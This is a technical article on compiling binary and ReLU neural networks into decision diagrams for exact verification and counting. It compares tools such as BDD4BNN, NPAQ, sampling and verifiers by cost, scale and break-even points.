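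The experiments support the method better than the bound does. Tang and colleagues trained ten networks to tell 0 from 1, with a design similar to that of Shi and colleagues. The new circuits had between 1,595 and 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for Chan and Darwiche's algorithm with the best of 100 random variable orders. They were smaller for all ten networks, by 37% in total, and computing the robustness of sample images took 23% less time. However, the running time for a single neuron with n inputs grows like 2ⁿ, because the algorithm goes through every combination of inputs. This is fast for a 3 × 3 filter but infeasible for a neuron that reads a whole image. Smaller neuron circuits also help the second stage, but the combined circuit can still become very large over a chain of joins.

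### Fully connected networks

BDD4BNN greatly improved on an earlier method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), which learned a network's diagram by repeatedly querying a satisfiability solver. The earlier method handled networks with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes. In the 2023 article's comparison on one image with up to five flips, the earlier method took 25,645 seconds and BDD4BNN took 0.09 seconds.

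Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with ten classes, after shrinking most of the images and making them black and white. They tried to compile the five smallest over all possible inputs, with a limit of eight hours:

| Network | Possible inputs | Test accuracy | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20:10 | 512 | 12% | about 0 s | 288 |
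| 16:32:10 | 65,536 | 29% | 0.8 s | 18,864 |
| 16:64:32:10 | 65,536 | 25% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36:15:10:10 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 27% | 10,925 s | 152.8 million |
| 64:10:10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 49% | over 8 hours | – |

The largest network they compiled completely takes 6 × 6 pixel images of digits and classifies about a quarter of them correctly, compared with around 10% for guessing among ten classes. The 64:10:10 network has fewer neurons but failed to compile, which suggests that the additional inputs were the main obstacle. The number of inputs is not decisive by itself, since the convolutional networks of Shi and colleagues have 256 inputs and still compile to a few thousand nodes, but full connection makes a network with many inputs much harder to compile.

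Larger networks were compiled only within Hamming balls, the sets of inputs within r bit flips of a given input. Zhang and colleagues tried to compile each of eight networks, with 64 to 784 inputs, around each of ten test images, one of each digit. Their tool, BDD4BNN, solved all 80 cases for each r up to 4, 75 at r = 5, and 48 at r = 6.

The width of the layers affected the time more than their number did. At r = 4, a 100:50:10 network took an average of 109 seconds, and doubling the hidden layer to 100 neurons increased this to 653 seconds. Adding a second hidden layer of 20 neurons to the original network reduced the time to 45 seconds, and adding two layers of 30 left it almost unchanged at 101 seconds. This fits the partial-sum bound, which depends on the first layer but not the later ones.

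Such a diagram is useful for safety because it covers every input in a neighbourhood. The 2023 article reports results for a 784:50:50:50:50:10 network with 87% accuracy. For six of ten test images, none of the 15.7 billion images within four pixel flips changed the network's answer. For an image of a 7, two flips could be enough to change it. The diagrams also show which wrong answers are possible. Around these ten images, the network's answer changed only to 3, 4 or 9. The guarantee does not cover a fifth flip, or changes such as shifting the digit by one pixel, which can flip far more than four pixels.

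### How much the diagrams compress

A compiled diagram should be much smaller than a list of all the inputs it covers. Whether BDD4BNN's diagrams are can be calculated from the published node counts. A ball of radius 4 around an image with 100 pixels contains

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,976

images. For the 100:100:50:10 network, BDD4BNN used 2,005,666 nodes on average, or about one node for every two images. The same calculation for other networks at r = 4 gives very different results:

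| Network | Images in the ball | Nodes | Images per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64:10:10 | 679,121 | 36,796 | 18 |
| 100:50:10 | 4,087,976 | 1,018,571 | 4 |
| 100:100:50:10 | 4,087,976 | 2,005,666 | 2 |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 15.7 billion | 493,820 | 32,000 |
| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | 15.7 billion | 86,413 | 182,000 |

The node counts include every node in the diagram manager, the software's shared store of nodes, so the final diagrams may be smaller. For the 100:100:50:10 network at r = 4, the 2023 article reports that the final diagram for the predicted class alone has 870,294 nodes on average, over a somewhat different set of images. That is still only about five images per node. For the 36:15:10:10 network over all inputs, the ten final diagrams total 153.4 million nodes, almost the same as the earlier figure for the manager, so the final diagrams are large in this case. They cover about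 450 inputs per node.

For the wide network with 100 inputs, then, compilation hardly compresses at all, because the diagram has to distinguish nearly as many cases as a list would. The diagram still has advantages over a list, since it can be conjoined with other diagrams or restricted to part of the ball, but a program could instead run the network on four million images one by one.

The networks with 784 inputs look far better, partly because the diagram for an answer only has to describe the ball if the network gives that answer throughout it. A ball of radius four contains the images that match the original in at least 780 of 784 pixels, and describing it takes a grid of 780 × 5 = 3,900 nodes. In the 2023 article's comparison with an approximate counter, the final diagrams for the 784:50:50:50:50:10 network at r = 4 averaged 3,901 nodes, which is the grid plus one end node. The approximate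 counter finished only three of 30 cases at this radius, and in those three the network's answer never changed within the ball.

A neuron with many inputs is also less likely to change its output when a few of them flip. If the products of inputs and weights had random signs, a sum of 784 products would typically be about 28 away from zero, and a sum of 100 about 10 away. Four flips change a sum by at most 8, so most neurons in the larger network would keep the same output throughout the ball, while many in the smaller one could change. Trained weights are not random and thresholds are not always zero, but the estimate agrees with the node counts.

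### More processors, and the distance to current models

In the 2023 article, 39 parallel workers cut the time to compile the 36:15:10:10 network over all inputs from 10,947 seconds to 111. The 64:10:10 network still did not finish in eight hours. If the work doubles with each input bit, a hundredfold speedup offsets fewer than seven extra bits, and this network has 28 more than the first.

Inside Hamming balls, the gain was roughly one flip. The article tests twelve networks, four of them trained on pictures of clothing instead of digits, with ten images each. The numbers of cases solved were:

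| Method | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sequential software | 108 of 120 | 69 of 120 |
| Parallel software, 1 worker | 112 of 120 | 86 of 120 |
| Parallel software, 39 workers | 119 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

Wide layers remained the obstacle. Even with 39 workers, the parallel version failed on eight of ten images at r = 5 for a 784:100:10 digit network, though it succeeded on all ten for the 784:50:50:50:50:10 network. Regions where only certain pixels can change were easier, and it solved all 120 cases with 25 randomly chosen pixels free and the rest fixed, which allows about 34 million images.

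These results date from 2020 to 2023, so newer software and hardware may go further. In 2025, Meel and coauthors still described the existing methods for analysing binary networks as either limited in scale or prone to soundness errors, meaning they can give wrong answers.

Current AI models are far larger than the networks compiled so far. The 36:15:10:10 network has 790 one-bit weights, not counting biases and normalization constants. The 784:100:10 network, which compiled only for small neighbourhoods, has 79,400. A language model with a billion weights has more than 12,000 times as many as the 784:100:10 network, and many current models are larger. Their inputs are also much larger. If each token (a word or part of a word) is one of about 65,000, it takes 16 bits to specify, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 16,000 input bits, while the fully connected networks compiled over all their inputs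 had at most 36.

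## When is compiling cheaper than solving each query directly?

A compiled network can answer many queries quickly, but other tools may be faster for a single query. Solvers and verifiers answer yes-or-no questions, approximate counters estimate how many inputs violate a property, and random sampling estimates how often violations occur.

### Yes-or-no questions

A satisfiability solver can stop at the first violation it finds, whereas a compiler has to represent all of them. The expander networks are an extreme case. They have no small DNNF, but a single run on the all-ones input shows that they can accept. If there is no violation, the solver has to rule out the whole input space, but it does not have to store a description of each part it has searched.

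For networks with real-valued weights, neural-network verifiers do the same job. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round of the field's annual competition, held in July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

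The best tools use branch and bound on graphics processors. They first compute upper and lower bounds on the outputs that hold for the whole input region. If these bounds rule out a violation, the task is finished. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is active, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until it has ruled out a violation in every case or found one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

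These tools handle much larger inputs than compilers do. To construct one of the benchmarks, a member of the organizing team ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 cases, although 14% timed out for the hardest network. The images were colour photographs, some with 3,072 input values, whereas the fully connected networks that BDD4BNN compiled completely had at most 36 input bits. This comparison somewhat favours the verifiers, because they only had to cover a small neighbourhood of each image, where each pixel can change by at most 8/255 of its range.

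When a verifier reports a violation, it is easy to check by running the network on the violating input, but a report that no violation exists is only as reliable as the software. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check. Compilation has the same problem, since a bug in the compiler can produce a diagram of the wrong function.

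The larger limitation is that a verifier does not count violating inputs. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that a few violating inputs are unsurprising in a network trained on data, and that one needs to know how many there are.

### Approximate counting

The tool NPAQ estimates how many inputs of a binary network have a given property. It writes the network and the property as clauses and passes them to an approximate counter.

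Like BDD4BNN, NPAQ first turns each neuron into an "at least k" constraint. It then uses a circuit to sort the neuron's input bits, ones first, and requires the k-th sorted bit to be 1. For x + z ≥ 2, the circuit is a single comparator that outputs the larger bit as y₁ and the smaller as y₂, and the encoding requires y₂ = 1. To save clauses, the encoding does not fully determine y₁. The formula therefore has two solutions, one for each value of y₁, although only x = z = 1 satisfies the constraint. The extra solution does not affect satisfiability, but it would double the count.

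NPAQ avoids this by counting the different settings of the original variables and ignoring the auxiliary ones. The result is correct if the encoding meets two conditions, which Baluta and colleagues call equi-witnessability:

- Every solution of the original constraint extends to at least one solution of the clauses.
- Every solution of the clauses, restricted to the original variables, is a solution of the original constraint.

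If two encodings meet these conditions and share no auxiliary variables, their conjunction also meets the conditions. NPAQ can therefore encode each neuron separately and join the results. Since a network's input determines the values of all its neurons, each input with the property is counted exactly once. The number of clauses grows linearly with the size of the network.

The counter, ApproxMC3, uses hashing. It adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough remain, a satisfiability solver lists them, and the counter doubles their number once for each constraint it added. If 20 parity constraints leave 50 solutions, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. Repeating the procedure with new random constraints makes the result more reliable.

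Some older approximate counters, based on local search or random walks, came without any guarantee, as Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, explain in their survey. Hashing makes a guarantee possible. If N is the true count and r the estimate, the counter ensures that

Pr[ N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses the tolerance ε and the risk of failure δ. NPAQ's default values are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate then lies between 556 and 1,800 in at least 80% of runs.

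Greater precision takes more time. For one of the questions about gender described below, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time from 0.27 to 3.23 hours. Also reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 increased it to 15.5 hours.

Baluta and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard for binary networks, by turning any CNF formula into a network and a property that have the same number of solutions as the formula. So no polynomial-time algorithm can meet the (ε, δ) guarantee for all networks unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time randomized algorithm can solve with one-sided error. NPAQ is consistent with this result because its satisfiability solver can take exponential time. Meel and de Colnet's polynomial-time estimator is also consistent with it, because the estimator needs a DNNF as input and doesn't include the hard step of compiling the network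 into one.

### Attacks, hidden triggers and fairness

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Encoding a network took at most a minute. NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 counting problems (97.1%) within the time limit of 24 hours each. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest design, which had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

The first experiments measured robustness on handwritten digits of 10 × 10 pixels. For a network with 100 hidden neurons, NPAQ estimated that 11% of the images within two pixel flips of a test image were misclassified, and 22% of those exactly five flips away. The experiments also compared ordinary networks with 16 given extra training on adversarial images, which are images altered to cause errors. The ordinary network had fewer misclassified neighbours in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Baluta and colleagues take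 this as support for an earlier claim that such training does not make binary networks more robust.

That conclusion is uncertain because, under the guarantee, two estimates of the same number can differ by a factor of up to 1.8² = 3.24, and the largest difference among the 16 comparisons is only a factor of 1.86. Averaging over 30 images should cancel some of the error, but many of the differences could still be noise.

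A second set of experiments examined trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the image contains a small trigger pattern. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added, but NPAQ counted successes over all 2⁹⁶ images that contain the trigger. For one network, the attack worked on 78% of the test images but on only 0.19% of the 2⁹⁶ images. The test figure is probably more relevant to an attacker who adds the trigger to real digits, since almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like noise.

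In the fairness tests, the networks predicted from 66 binary features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ counted how often the prediction changes when only marital status, gender or race changes. On average, it changed for 19% of all possible inputs. The direction of the bias differed between networks trained on the same data. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In another, the same change raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. These percentages weight all combinations of features equally, including many that no real person has.

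### BDD4BNN against NPAQ

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN and NPAQ on four networks that classify digits. They tested each network on ten images, allowing up to two, three or four pixel flips, for a total of 120 cases. BDD4BNN gave exact counts for all 120, and NPAQ finished 115. On those 115, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster, averaged over the images for each network and flip limit.

BDD4BNN's lead over NPAQ shrinks quickly as the neighbourhood grows. For the 100:100:10 network, BDD4BNN was 416 times faster at r = 2, 40 times at r = 3 and 5 times at r = 4. From r = 2 to r = 4, NPAQ's average time grew by a factor of 14 and BDD4BNN's by a factor of about 1,000. At r = 6, BDD4BNN ran out of memory on all ten images. Approximate counting may well be the better choice for neighbourhoods this large, although the comparison between the two tools stops at r = 4. In experiments by Baluta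 and colleagues, NPAQ finished all 30 images at exactly five flips for a network with the same layer sizes.

The exact counts also allowed a check of NPAQ's estimates. Of the 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8, 19 were too high and 7 were too low. The guarantee was for at least 80%, or 92 estimates. Chance could easily explain a shortfall of three, so the result does not show that the guarantee fails, but it does show that errors larger than a factor of 1.8 occur at these settings.

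However, at least one of the published averages must be wrong. For the 100:100:50:10 network at r = 4, the paper reports that an average of 97% of images are misclassified. But it also reports that the share is at most 3% around four of the ten test images, so the average would have to be below 70%.

### Random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to run the model on random inputs and count the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within e of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

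n = ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, n is ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 runs. That is enough for a model of any size, because the formula does not depend on the number of inputs, neurons or weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling methods, such as the one in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* by Baluta, Chua, Meel and Saxena, only need to run the model, so they work for both real-valued and binary networks.

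Sampling works poorly for rare violations. If the violation rate is p, the probability of seeing at least one violation in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. For a violation that occurs once in a billion inputs, that is about 3 billion samples. Measuring its rate to within 10% with the same confidence requires about 384 violations, or 384 billion samples. After 38,000 samples without a violation, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 12,700.

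Baluta and colleagues give this as their reason for not using sampling, but most of the rates they report are not very low. The lowest in the trojan experiments is 0.15%. At that rate, 4,000 random images would give six successes on average, enough to match NPAQ's default guarantee of being within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. The neighbourhoods in the robustness experiments are also small enough to check completely. The largest contains about 75 million images, and a modern processor can run a small binary network on all of them in minutes.

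The table compares the methods on two networks at r = 4. The times for running the network assume ten billion multiplications per second, a modest speed for one-bit weights. The other times are averages from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| | 100:100:10 | 784:30:50:50:50:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the neighbourhood | 4.1 million | 15.7 billion |
| 38,000 random samples | under 0.1 s | about 0.1 s |
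| Running the network on every image | about 5 s | about 13 hours |
| BDD4BNN | 662 s | 6 s |
| NPAQ | 3,862 s | 7,979 s (8 of 10 images) |

For the first network, neither BDD4BNN nor NPAQ is worth using for a single count, because a program can try every image. Compilation is clearly faster than trying every image only for the second network. Sampling is faster still, but it cannot show that there are no violations.

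Exact methods are most valuable for such proofs. BDD4BNN proved that, for eight of the ten test images, flipping up to six pixels never causes the second network to make an error. About 319 trillion images lie within six flips of each test image. Even if three billion samples from that set contained no errors, there could still be about 319,000 errors in the full set.

If the only question is whether a violation exists, a solver or verifier can answer it exactly without building a diagram. An exact count is necessary when violations exist but are too rare to sample and a tolerance like NPAQ's is too coarse. The alternative to compilation is then an exact counter, which also has to search the whole space but returns only a number.

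### The break-even point

Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off between their method and NPAQ's: building a decision diagram is expensive and later analysis is cheap, while writing the clauses is cheap and every count is expensive. Let C be the time to compile, q the time for a query on the compiled circuit and s the time for the same query with another method. Compiling is faster in total if the number of queries is greater than

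C / (s − q).

If s is no larger than q, compiling never pays off.

For the 100:100:10 network at r = 4, BDD4BNN needed an average of 653 seconds to build the diagrams and 9 seconds to count the misclassified images. NPAQ needed 3,862 seconds per count. The break-even point is 653/(3,862 − 9) ≈ 0.17 queries, so compiling is faster from the first query. If a solver took 30 seconds per query, the break-even point would be 653/(30 − 9) ≈ 31, and compiling would take less time in total from the 32nd query. Compiling is never faster than trying all 4.1 million images in 5 seconds, because each query on the diagrams takes 9 seconds.

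The number of queries in this formula is easy to overestimate, because each diagram covers the neighbourhood of only one image. Building diagrams for 1,000 images at 653 seconds each would take more than a week. Further queries about the same neighbourhood can use the existing diagram:

- How many of the errors lead to each wrong class?
- Which pixels have the same value in all images that the network mistakes for a 2?
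- How many errors remain if certain pixels are fixed?
- How likely is an error if some pixels flip more often than others?

NPAQ would need a new count for most of these questions, and it does not support unequal probabilities, which Baluta and colleagues leave to future work. BDD4BNN can also reuse its existing diagrams to help find the largest safe radius. To shrink a neighbourhood, it conjoins the diagrams with a smaller Hamming ball. To enlarge the neighbourhood by one flip, it compiles only the images at the new distance and adds them to the old diagrams.

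Changing the weights makes the diagram invalid, because even a small update can change the decision on some inputs, and the old diagram can't be used to identify them. This rules out compilation for many uses during development. For example, the experiments on adversarial training involved 16 retrained networks and 30 images, so compilation would have required 480 new sets of diagrams.

Compilation is therefore best suited to models that stay fixed and receive many queries. Product configuration is a good example. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* cites the carmaker Renault, whose configuration tool uses compiled rules to respond to customers interactively. A binary neural network built into a device is also a plausible candidate, since its weights may not change for years.

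### Cheaper compilation and faster queries

Two papers, from 2025 and 2026, aim to lower C and q for constraint systems in general. The distributed framework reduces C by dividing the compilation among many processors. Its compiler, dkc, creates subproblems by fixing some variables to different values, so that each assignment belongs to exactly one subproblem. Each worker compiles its subproblems and keeps the circuits in its own memory. Joining all the circuits with an or-gate gives a d-DNNF for the whole system, but no single machine has to store it. To count solutions, a coordinator sends the query to all workers and adds up their results.

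The authors tested dkc on formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Compiler | Formulas compiled |
|---|---|
| d4 on one processor core | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc compiled about 50% more formulas than d4. On some formulas it was slower than d4, probably because dividing the problem interferes with the choice of variable order that keeps d4's circuit small.

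A second experiment measured query times with batches of 1,000 queries, each fixing some of the variables. On an ordinary compiled circuit, the 500 satisfiability queries in a batch typically took less than 0.1 seconds in total, or under 0.2 milliseconds each. Distributing the circuit across machines made these queries slower, because sending messages took longer than the computation. Distribution began to speed up counting when one machine took more than a second to answer the batch's 300 counting queries.

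The batches also included a query called direct access, which returns the k-th solution in a fixed order. For each variable in turn, the algorithm counts the remaining solutions in which that variable is 0. If there are at least k, it sets the variable to 0. Otherwise it sets the variable to 1 and subtracts the count from k. The three-input neuron from the first section accepts 010, 100, 110 and 111 (in the order ABC). Suppose we want the third of these, so k = 3. Only one has A = 0, so the algorithm sets A = 1 and k = 2. Only one of the remaining three has B = 0, so it sets B = 1 and k = 1. One of the remaining two has C = 0, so it sets C = 0 and returns 110.

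Choosing k at random makes every solution equally likely. In a safety check, one can therefore draw typical examples of a violation even if it occurs only once in a billion inputs. Sampling inputs at random would almost never find one, and a verifier may return the same kind of violation every time. Direct access is slow on a distributed circuit because each variable requires another exchange of messages between the machines.

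*Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (Lagniez and Lonca, 2025) reduces both C and q by simplifying the formula before compilation. Its most effective step removes variables determined by other variables, such as the output of an and-gate. This leaves the number of solutions unchanged, and a program can compute the missing values afterwards. For direct access, the removed variables must come later in the order than the variables that determine them.

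With this preprocessing step, d4 compiled 55 more of the 1,425 test formulas than it did without preprocessing. The gain was 47 when the step had to respect a fixed variable order. Simplifications that keep all the variables gained only 8. Queries on the smaller circuits were up to about ten times faster. When the task was to draw 10,000 random solutions reproducibly, timeouts fell from 391 to 173.

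The second approach looks promising for neural networks because a network's inputs determine all its other variables, but neither paper reports separate results for them. Lagniez and Lonca's method detects only equivalences and "and", "or" and "exclusive or" gates, so it would not detect a majority neuron as a single gate. However, a sorting circuit like NPAQ's consists of and-gates and or-gates, and the method could remove the gates' variables if the clauses defined each gate completely.

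## What changes when inputs and activations are real numbers?

Most neural networks take real numbers as inputs and pass real numbers from layer to layer. Their neurons are often rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum h = w·x + b of its inputs and outputs h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, encode a neuron with output y as two rules:

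- If h > 0, then y = h.
- Otherwise, y = 0.

The comparison "h > 0" is an arithmetic atom, a statement about real numbers that is true or false for any input. A safety property adds more atoms, such as "the output is at least 0.5". A formula can combine atoms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were Boolean variables. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether such a formula has a solution, and the theory here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

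An ordinary compiler can compile the formula if each atom is replaced with a separate Boolean variable, but the resulting circuit can give wrong answers because the compiler does not account for what the atoms mean.

### Parts that share a number but no atom

Masina, Civini and colleagues (2026), in *d-DNNF Modulo Theories*, illustrate the problem with a formula over two real variables:

(x₁ ≤ 0 ∨ x₂ ≤ 0) ∧ (x₁ ≥ 1 ∨ x₂ ≥ 1)

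No atom occurs in both clauses, so the compiler treats them as independent and joins their circuits with an and-gate. The and-gate is decomposable over the Boolean variables, but both of its inputs depend on x₁ and x₂. The circuit therefore accepts assignments in which x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1 are both true, although no real number satisfies both.

This makes both kinds of query unreliable. Each clause has three solutions over its own two atoms, so the circuit counts 3 × 3 = 9 solutions. Real values of x₁ and x₂ can satisfy only two of them, one with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1 and the other with x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1. If we set x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 to true, the satisfiability pass still finds a solution, but that solution is impossible because neither variable can then be at least 1.

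SMT solvers check the arithmetic for such contradictions during the search, and if the current assignment is impossible, they add a clause that excludes it. Masina and colleagues explain that this does not work for compilation, because the compiler splits the formula into two parts and processes them separately, and neither part contains a contradiction by itself.

Their solution is to add all the necessary arithmetic before compiling. A theory lemma is a clause that is always true because of arithmetic, such as "not both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1". The method has four steps:

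1. List enough theory lemmas to exclude every impossible assignment that satisfies the formula.
2. Add the lemmas to the formula.
3. Replace the atoms with Boolean variables and compile as usual.
4. Answer queries on the circuit as in the Boolean case.

The example needs one lemma for x₁ and one for x₂. Because the lemmas connect the two clauses, the compiler can no longer separate them, and the circuit has just the two possible solutions:

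[x₁ ≤ 0 ∧ ¬(x₁ ≥ 1) ∧ ¬(x₂ ≤ 0) ∧ x₂ ≥ 1] ∨ [¬(x₁ ≤ 0) ∧ x₁ ≥ 1 ∧ x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ ¬(x₂ ≥ 1)]

Masina and colleagues prove that, on a d-DNNF compiled this way, it takes polynomial time to check satisfiability, to check whether the formula implies a given clause, and to count the possible assignments to the atoms. Listing these assignments takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the list. Checking whether one formula implies another, or whether the two are equivalent, also takes polynomial time if both are compiled into OBDDs with the same variable order or SDDs with the same vtree.

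Checking whether a formula is valid, meaning true for all inputs, needs a second encoding. The formula x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 0 holds for every real number, but a Boolean check finds that it is false when both atoms are false. That assignment is impossible because x would have to be above 1 and below 0. The second encoding joins the formula to the negation of the lemmas with an "or", so the result is true on every impossible assignment. Adding the lemmas with an "and" would leave it false there. Checking whether a given combination of atoms guarantees the formula also needs the "or" encoding.

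### Tests on synthetic formulas

Masina and colleagues tested the method on 450 synthetic formulas in linear real arithmetic, but not on any neural networks. Far more of the formulas compiled into d-DNNFs than into OBDDs or SDDs within the time limits. Listing the lemmas took most of the time for d-DNNFs, even with 45 parallel processes. The finished circuits were usually smaller than the original formulas, although this comparison leaves out the formulas that failed to compile.

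For the counting test, Masina and colleagues chose the 100 problems whose lemmas took longest to list and ran ten queries on each. The d-DNNFs answered each of the 1,000 queries in a fraction of a second. The SMT solver MathSAT, which had to list all possible assignments one by one, exceeded the ten-minute limit on 556 of them. Masina and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was easy to win, because they knew of no SMT tool designed for this kind of counting. Both approaches took a fraction of a second when they only had to check whether the formula implies a clause.

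Every atom that a query uses must be known at compile time. If the compiled formula contains the atom "output ≥ 0.5" but not "output ≥ 0.6", a query about the second threshold requires a new compilation. The same applies to the bounds of an input region, so checking robustness around many inputs requires many sets of atoms.

### How many patterns a network has

The activation pattern of a ReLU network for a given input is the set of neurons that are active, meaning their weighted sum is positive. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each neuron either always outputs its weighted sum or always outputs 0, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. If the input space is bounded, each region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides.

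In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron divides the input space along a flat boundary. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, recall the classical formula for m such boundaries in n dimensions. If the boundaries are in general position, as they are with random weights, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m boundaries. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, the sum is about 1.9 × 10¹³. If the network has at least as many inputs as neurons, every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs. A first layer of 100 neurons that takes all 784 pixels of a digit image as input can therefore have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

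A circuit can be much smaller than the number of patterns it covers, so these numbers don't rule out compilation. But the number of lemmas is also a problem. With 10 inputs and neurons in general position, any ten neurons can be active or inactive in every combination, while any eleven have exactly one impossible combination out of 2,048. Each set of eleven therefore gives one lemma with eleven atoms, and a layer of 100 neurons has C(100, 11), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, of these lemmas. Listing them all is infeasible, though some may follow from others, so a smaller set could be enough.

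Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the patterns is #P-complete for networks with one hidden layer, even if each neuron only compares two inputs. Suppose three such neurons are active if x₁ > x₂, x₂ > x₃ and x₁ > x₃ respectively. Only six of the eight patterns are possible, because the third neuron must be active if the first two are active, and inactive if the first two are inactive. Each of these two lemmas must involve all three atoms, since any two of the atoms can be true or false in every combination.

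The hardness result also limits the method of Masina and colleagues. Once the lemmas for such a layer are compiled into a d-DNNF, the number of patterns can be computed in linear time. Listing and compiling the lemmas must therefore take more than polynomial time for some networks with one hidden layer, unless #P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

For typical networks, the number of inputs is a larger obstacle than the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions in randomly initialized networks has an upper bound that depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on depth, although the maximum grows exponentially with depth. For N neurons and n inputs, their estimate is about Nⁿ/n!. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions that a two-dimensional plane through the input space crosses. The count began near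 N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 neurons, and changed little during training.

### From patterns to probabilities

For binary inputs, dividing the number of violating inputs by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of a violation when all inputs are equally likely. Counting activation patterns doesn't give a probability, because patterns can cover different shares of the input space. If a neuron is active when x > 0.99, for example, its two patterns cover 1% and 99% of the inputs between 0 and 1. Some patterns cover no volume at all. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two inputs and six neurons in which seven patterns occur, two of them only on half-lines. The seven patterns produce only three different linear functions.

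A network with a single neuron shows how to get from patterns to probabilities. It has two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, x + y − 1). An output of 0.5 or more is a violation. The two atoms "the neuron is active" and "the output is at least 0.5" allow three combinations, since an inactive neuron outputs 0:

| Neuron | Violation | Inputs | Probability, all inputs equally likely | Probability, density 2x |
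|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | no | x + y ≤ 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| active | no | 1 < x + y < 1.5 | 3/8 | 11/24 |
| active | yes | x + y ≥ 1.5 | 1/8 | 5/24 |

One of the three combinations is a violation, but its probability is 1/8 if all inputs are equally likely. The probability rises to 5/24 if x has density 2x, which makes larger values more common.

Ordinary weighted counting cannot compute these probabilities from the atoms alone, because the atoms depend on the same inputs and are not independent. The neuron is active with probability 1/2, and the output is at least 0.5 with probability 1/8. An and-gate would multiply the two and give 1/16, but the probability that both hold is 1/8.

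Weighted model integration solves this by integrating over each combination of atoms separately. For a formula Δ and a density w, the weighted model integral is

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx,

where the sum runs over all possible assignments μ to the atoms that satisfy Δ, and each integral covers the inputs that match μ. In the table, the formula "the output is at least 0.5" has one such assignment, with integral 5/24 for the density 2x. The conditional probability of one formula given another is the integral for both together divided by the integral for the condition.

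Morettin and colleagues use this method to verify machine learning models. The density can itself be a model learned from data, so the result describes the inputs that the network is likely to encounter. In one experiment, they trained small ReLU networks to predict from three features whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year. The training data were synthetic, and in one version women had lower hourly wages. The network trained on that version reached 90% accuracy. Gender was not among its inputs, but the gap between its predictions for women and men grew sharply as its accuracy improved. The computed probabilities are exact for the learned population model, which only approximates the real population.

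The difficulty comes from the number of polytopes, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and from integrating over each one. Integrating is at least as hard as computing the polytope's volume, which is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. Compilation can help with the number of polytopes by describing many combinations compactly, but a d-DNNF does not combine their volumes, so each combination still needs its own integral.

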